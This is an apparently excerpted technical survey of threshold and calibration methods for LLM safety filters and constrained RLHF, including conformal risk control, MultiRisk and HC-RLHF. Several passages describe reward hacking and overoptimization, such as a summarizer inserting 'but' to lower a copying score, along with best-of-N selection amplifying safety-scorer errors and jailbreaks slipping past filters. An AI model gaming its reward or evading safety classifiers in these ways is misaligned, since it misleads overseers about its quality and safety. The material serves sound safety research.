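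The hard cap was tested on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 responses that people labeled as refusing or complying. When Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, supplied the risk scores, the linear program selected safe responses for 419 requests. The best simple filter, which removed responses above a risk cutoff and returned the most helpful one left, did so for 338. The paper attributes the gain to mixing in responses that the classifier rated 10% to 50% likely to be unsafe. A filter with a 50% cutoff would also allow those responses, so how the two methods weigh helpfulness against risk probably matters too.

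The other 21 selections, or 4.8%, were unsafe according to the human labels. When each model scored the responses itself, the expected share of unsafe selections was 5.1% for Llama 2 7B but 41.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, which was worse than all six comparison methods. The cap applied to the models' own risk scores in both cases.

A developer who wants the cap to hold for each returned text can first remove every candidate whose risk exceeds T. The linear program then returns the most helpful remaining candidate instead of a mixture. In the example with a cap of 0.5, every user would receive B, and average helpfulness would fall from 1.5 to 1.

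## Setting thresholds when cost scores are unreliable

A program can count words exactly, but it can only estimate harm or quality. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful, and a filter blocks every reply whose harm score exceeds a threshold. If the scorer gives 10% of the harmful replies a score below the threshold, the filter releases 5 harmful replies. The measured violation rate is still zero, because no released reply scored above the threshold.

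Choosing among many candidates can make this worse. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) warns that when both the reward and the safety score contain errors, picking the highest reward can amplify the safety scorer's mistakes. In the example, each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and passing the filter. If the program generates 20 candidates per prompt and the harmful ones that pass get the highest rewards, as detailed answers to dangerous questions might, it returns a harmful reply 9.5% of the time. With 100 candidates, the figure is 39%.

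### Choosing a cutoff from labeled outputs

A stricter cutoff catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. *Conformal risk control* chooses the cutoff with a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs with known labels that the developer did not use to train the scorer. *CORA* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate phone apps. The agent carries out an action only if its risk score is at or below the cutoff. If α is the highest acceptable rate of harmful actions, the developer picks the highest cutoff that satisfies

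(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labeled examples and k is the number of harmful ones that would pass. With 999 labeled replies and a limit of 1%, the developer can raise the cutoff until nine harmful replies pass. With 99 labeled replies, none may pass. With fewer than 99, no cutoff satisfies the condition, so the developer has to block everything or collect more labels.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Suppose the developer knew all 1,000 labels, including the new reply's, and chose the cutoff so that at most 1% of the 1,000 replies were harmful and passed. The new reply is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is harmful and passes is at most 1%. The developer doesn't actually know the new reply's label, so the formula adds 1 to k as if that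 reply were harmful and passed, which can only make the cutoff stricter.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new replies. If a calibration set happens to contain few of the cases that fool the scorer, the cutoff will be too loose. The rate is also a share of all replies, including blocked ones. If the filter releases only 100 of 1,000 replies and 10 of those 100 are harmful, the rate is 1%, even though 10% of the released replies are harmful. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that ordinary acceptance cutoffs generally don't control the error rate among accepted answers.

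*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted outputs directly. It tries up to 200 cutoffs on a confidence score, from strictest to loosest, and requires each one to satisfy

measured error rate + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) ≤ α

where m is the number of calibration outputs the cutoff accepts. The search stops at the first failure and keeps the last cutoff that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted outputs is then at most α. This takes far more data. With δ = 10% and a limit of 1%, a cutoff would need about 15,000 accepted outputs without a single error. If each output is simply right or wrong, an exact binomial bound would need only 230.

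### Several limits at once with MultiRisk

Many systems check an output for more than one problem. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a series of filters that run in a fixed order. The first filter whose score exceeds its cutoff determines what the user receives. For example, a high harm score could trigger a refusal, and a high uncertainty score could add a warning to the answer. Each response has a cost to the provider, who sets a limit on each average cost.

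These limits cap the cost of intervening, not the share of harmful answers that get through. A stricter harm filter refuses more often, which uses more of its limit, and MultiRisk chooses the strictest cutoff the limit allows. Suppose each refusal costs 1, the limit is 0.1 and there are 999 calibration examples. The condition is again (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.1, but k now counts refusals, so the filter can refuse at most 99 of the examples. If 20% of the answers were harmful, about half or more of those would pass the filter.

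The second filter is harder to calibrate because it receives only the answers that pass the first, whose cutoff comes from the same data. If the first cutoff is a little too loose, more answers reach the second filter and raise its cost. MultiRisk therefore calibrates the second filter as if the first were slightly looser than it is. If costs range from 0 to 1, the first filter's total cost on the 999 examples may be up to 99. MultiRisk recomputes the first cutoff with a total of at most 98 when it calibrates the second filter.

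Joshi and colleagues prove that the average cost of each response to a new example is then within its limit. The proof assumes exchangeability, known bounds on the costs, and limits that the loosest cutoffs can meet. A simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, sets each cutoff from the calibration average alone, but its costs can exceed the limits by any amount.

The researchers tested both versions on answers from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. Llama Guard 3 supplied two harm scores, one for violent crime, weapons and self-harm and the other for nonviolent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, used as a measure of the model's uncertainty. If any score exceeded its cutoff, the user received a fixed refusal. The cost of refusing was the refusal's unhelpfulness, as scored by Safe RLHF's reward model.

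The researchers raised one limit at a time from 10% to 50% of the highest cost in the calibration data, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Both versions kept all three average costs close to their limits. They also achieved a lower (better) objective than Learn Then Test, an earlier method that corrects for testing many cutoffs.

That advantage is weak evidence of the quality of the answers. The objective adds up the unhelpfulness of the answers that pass every filter. A refused answer adds nothing, so refusing more often always improves the objective, and a cautious method that leaves part of its refusal limit unused will look worse. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmful answers got through. A developer who wants to limit those would need harm labels and a condition like the one in *CORA*.

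### Testing a trained model before release

Calibrating a cutoff leaves the model unchanged. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, instead train a model to meet an average cost limit and then test whether it does. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set. During training, a Lagrange multiplier enforces a pessimistic version of Safe RLHF's constraint:

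average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ d

The extra term is a safety margin. Training checks the constraint on the same prompts many times, so the model can appear to meet it partly by chance. K is larger when the held-out set or the training batches are small, because this makes the averages less certain.

The trained model next answers the m held-out prompts. The program releases the model only if

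average cost + t × (standard deviation/√m) ≤ d

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted chance of error. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. Suppose there are 400 held-out prompts, the standard deviation is 4, the permitted error is 10% and the threshold is 0. The margin is then about 0.26. A model with an average cost of −0.3 passes, but one with an average of −0.2 fails, even though its measured average is below the threshold.

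The 10% is an upper bound on the probability that a run of the whole procedure releases a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. It doesn't mean that 90% of released models meet the threshold. If every trained model exceeded the threshold, up to 10% of runs could still release one, and all the released models would be over it. The guarantee also assumes that each held-out set is used for only one test, so it no longer holds if a developer retrains and retests on the same prompts until a model passes.

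In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never released a model over the threshold. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. However, every trained model passed the test, so the trials don't show whether HC-RLHF would reject a model over the threshold. In single runs with Llama 3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. GPT-4 also rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful, by 55% to 30% on 100 test prompts.

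All of this concerns the average score from a learned cost model, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The threshold of 0 also means less here, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

### When the prompts change

MultiRisk and HC-RLHF both require new prompts to resemble the ones used for calibration or testing. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. In the opening example, suppose a new jailbreak spreads and raises the number of harmful replies from 50 to 200 per 1,000. If the scorer still misses 10% of them, 20 get through instead of 5. The miss rate would probably rise too, because people share the prompts that work.

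A new version of the model can have the same effect, since its outputs may differ from those in the calibration set. The developer then needs new labels even if users ask the same questions as before.

### When higher scores stop meaning better text

Training itself can push a model toward outputs that the scorer measures unreliably. For example, Chan and colleagues' summarizer lowered its copying score by inserting "but". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels. Optimizing an imperfect proxy too far can lower true quality, and they call this *overoptimization*.

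In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used thresholds to stop training from pushing a score too far. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the model's line had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

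When the researchers maximized either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of values differed from the individual proxy points. To find it, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from ten training runs.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The multiplier that weights each reward can therefore become negative, so training raises a reward that is below its proxy point and lowers one that is above it. Requiring each reward only to be *at least* its proxy point did slightly worse, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past the useful range. Thresholds 10% higher or lower than the proxy points also did worse.

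The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and no human rated the replies. The researchers also used the same evaluation score to choose the thresholds and to judge the results. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the true measure of quality. One version adjusts the thresholds within a single training run but must still query the evaluation score repeatedly.

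A later test with larger models was less encouraging. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B with proxy reward models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and a gold model built on Llama 3 8B. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but quality, as measured by the gold model, continued to change.

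One reason is that very different texts can have the same proxy score. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, but on only 58.1% when they contained tokens that the data didn't support. Guessing would give 50%. The study's own method penalizes such tokens instead of capping the score, and achieved the highest gold reward in these tests.

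*IR³* (2026) tries to separate a learned reward into a legitimate part and a part that reflects exploitation of flaws. One of its four remedies uses a multiplier to cap the average of the second part, which helps only if the separation is accurate.

### Meeting limits on a sample

Even a perfectly accurate cost score leaves sampling error, because a developer can test only some of the conversations a system will have. *CAPO* (Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization; Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) searches for a system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task, without changing the agent's weights. In each round, another language model rewrites promising prompts using examples of the agent's failures. CAPO ranks the resulting prompts by task success minus their costs, each scaled by a multiplier that rises when the best prompts exceed that cost's limit.

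The main test used simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 as agents. The limits applied to requests for a human agent, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and prompt length. CAPO met all three limits in all six combinations of company and model. The initial prompt and two other search methods, APO and GEPA, each met all three in one combination. Another search method, MOPO, did not meet all three in any combination.

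In Dong and colleagues' table, their best prompt within the limits matched or beat the initial prompt's accuracy in five of the six combinations. They say it did so in all six, but for the airline with GPT-5.1, accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, although the initial prompt had exceeded the limits.

Some of the limits were only narrowly met. For the airline with GPT-5 mini, the prompt had 4,980 characters against a limit of 5,000, and the agent made 104.9% more tool calls than the reference against a limit of 105%. The prompt length is the same in every conversation, so it will stay within its limit. The tool-call figure is an average over the test tasks and could easily exceed 105% on new ones. According to the study, its results show feasibility on the evaluation set but do not guarantee it for the population.

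Searching over many prompts increases the risk. Suppose the limit allows a request for a human in at most 65% of conversations, and a prompt's true rate is 70%. In a test of 40 conversations, its measured rate will be 65% or lower about 30% of the time. If the search tries ten such prompts, each on its own 40 conversations, at least one will appear to meet the limit about 97% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends deciding when to stop a prompt search with a protected source of evidence about quality, separate from the judge that guides the search.

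Adding random noise to the costs that CAPO uses to update its multipliers and check its limits also led to violations. The retail prompt still met its limits under mild noise, but the airline and telecom prompts each exceeded at least one limit.

A developer could reduce this risk by giving the chosen prompt a final test like HC-RLHF's, on conversations the search never used. If 25 of 40 new conversations included a request for a human, the measured rate would be 62.5%. But the 90% upper confidence bound would be about 72%, so the prompt would fail the 65% limit. At the same measured rate, the prompt would need about 620 conversations to pass.
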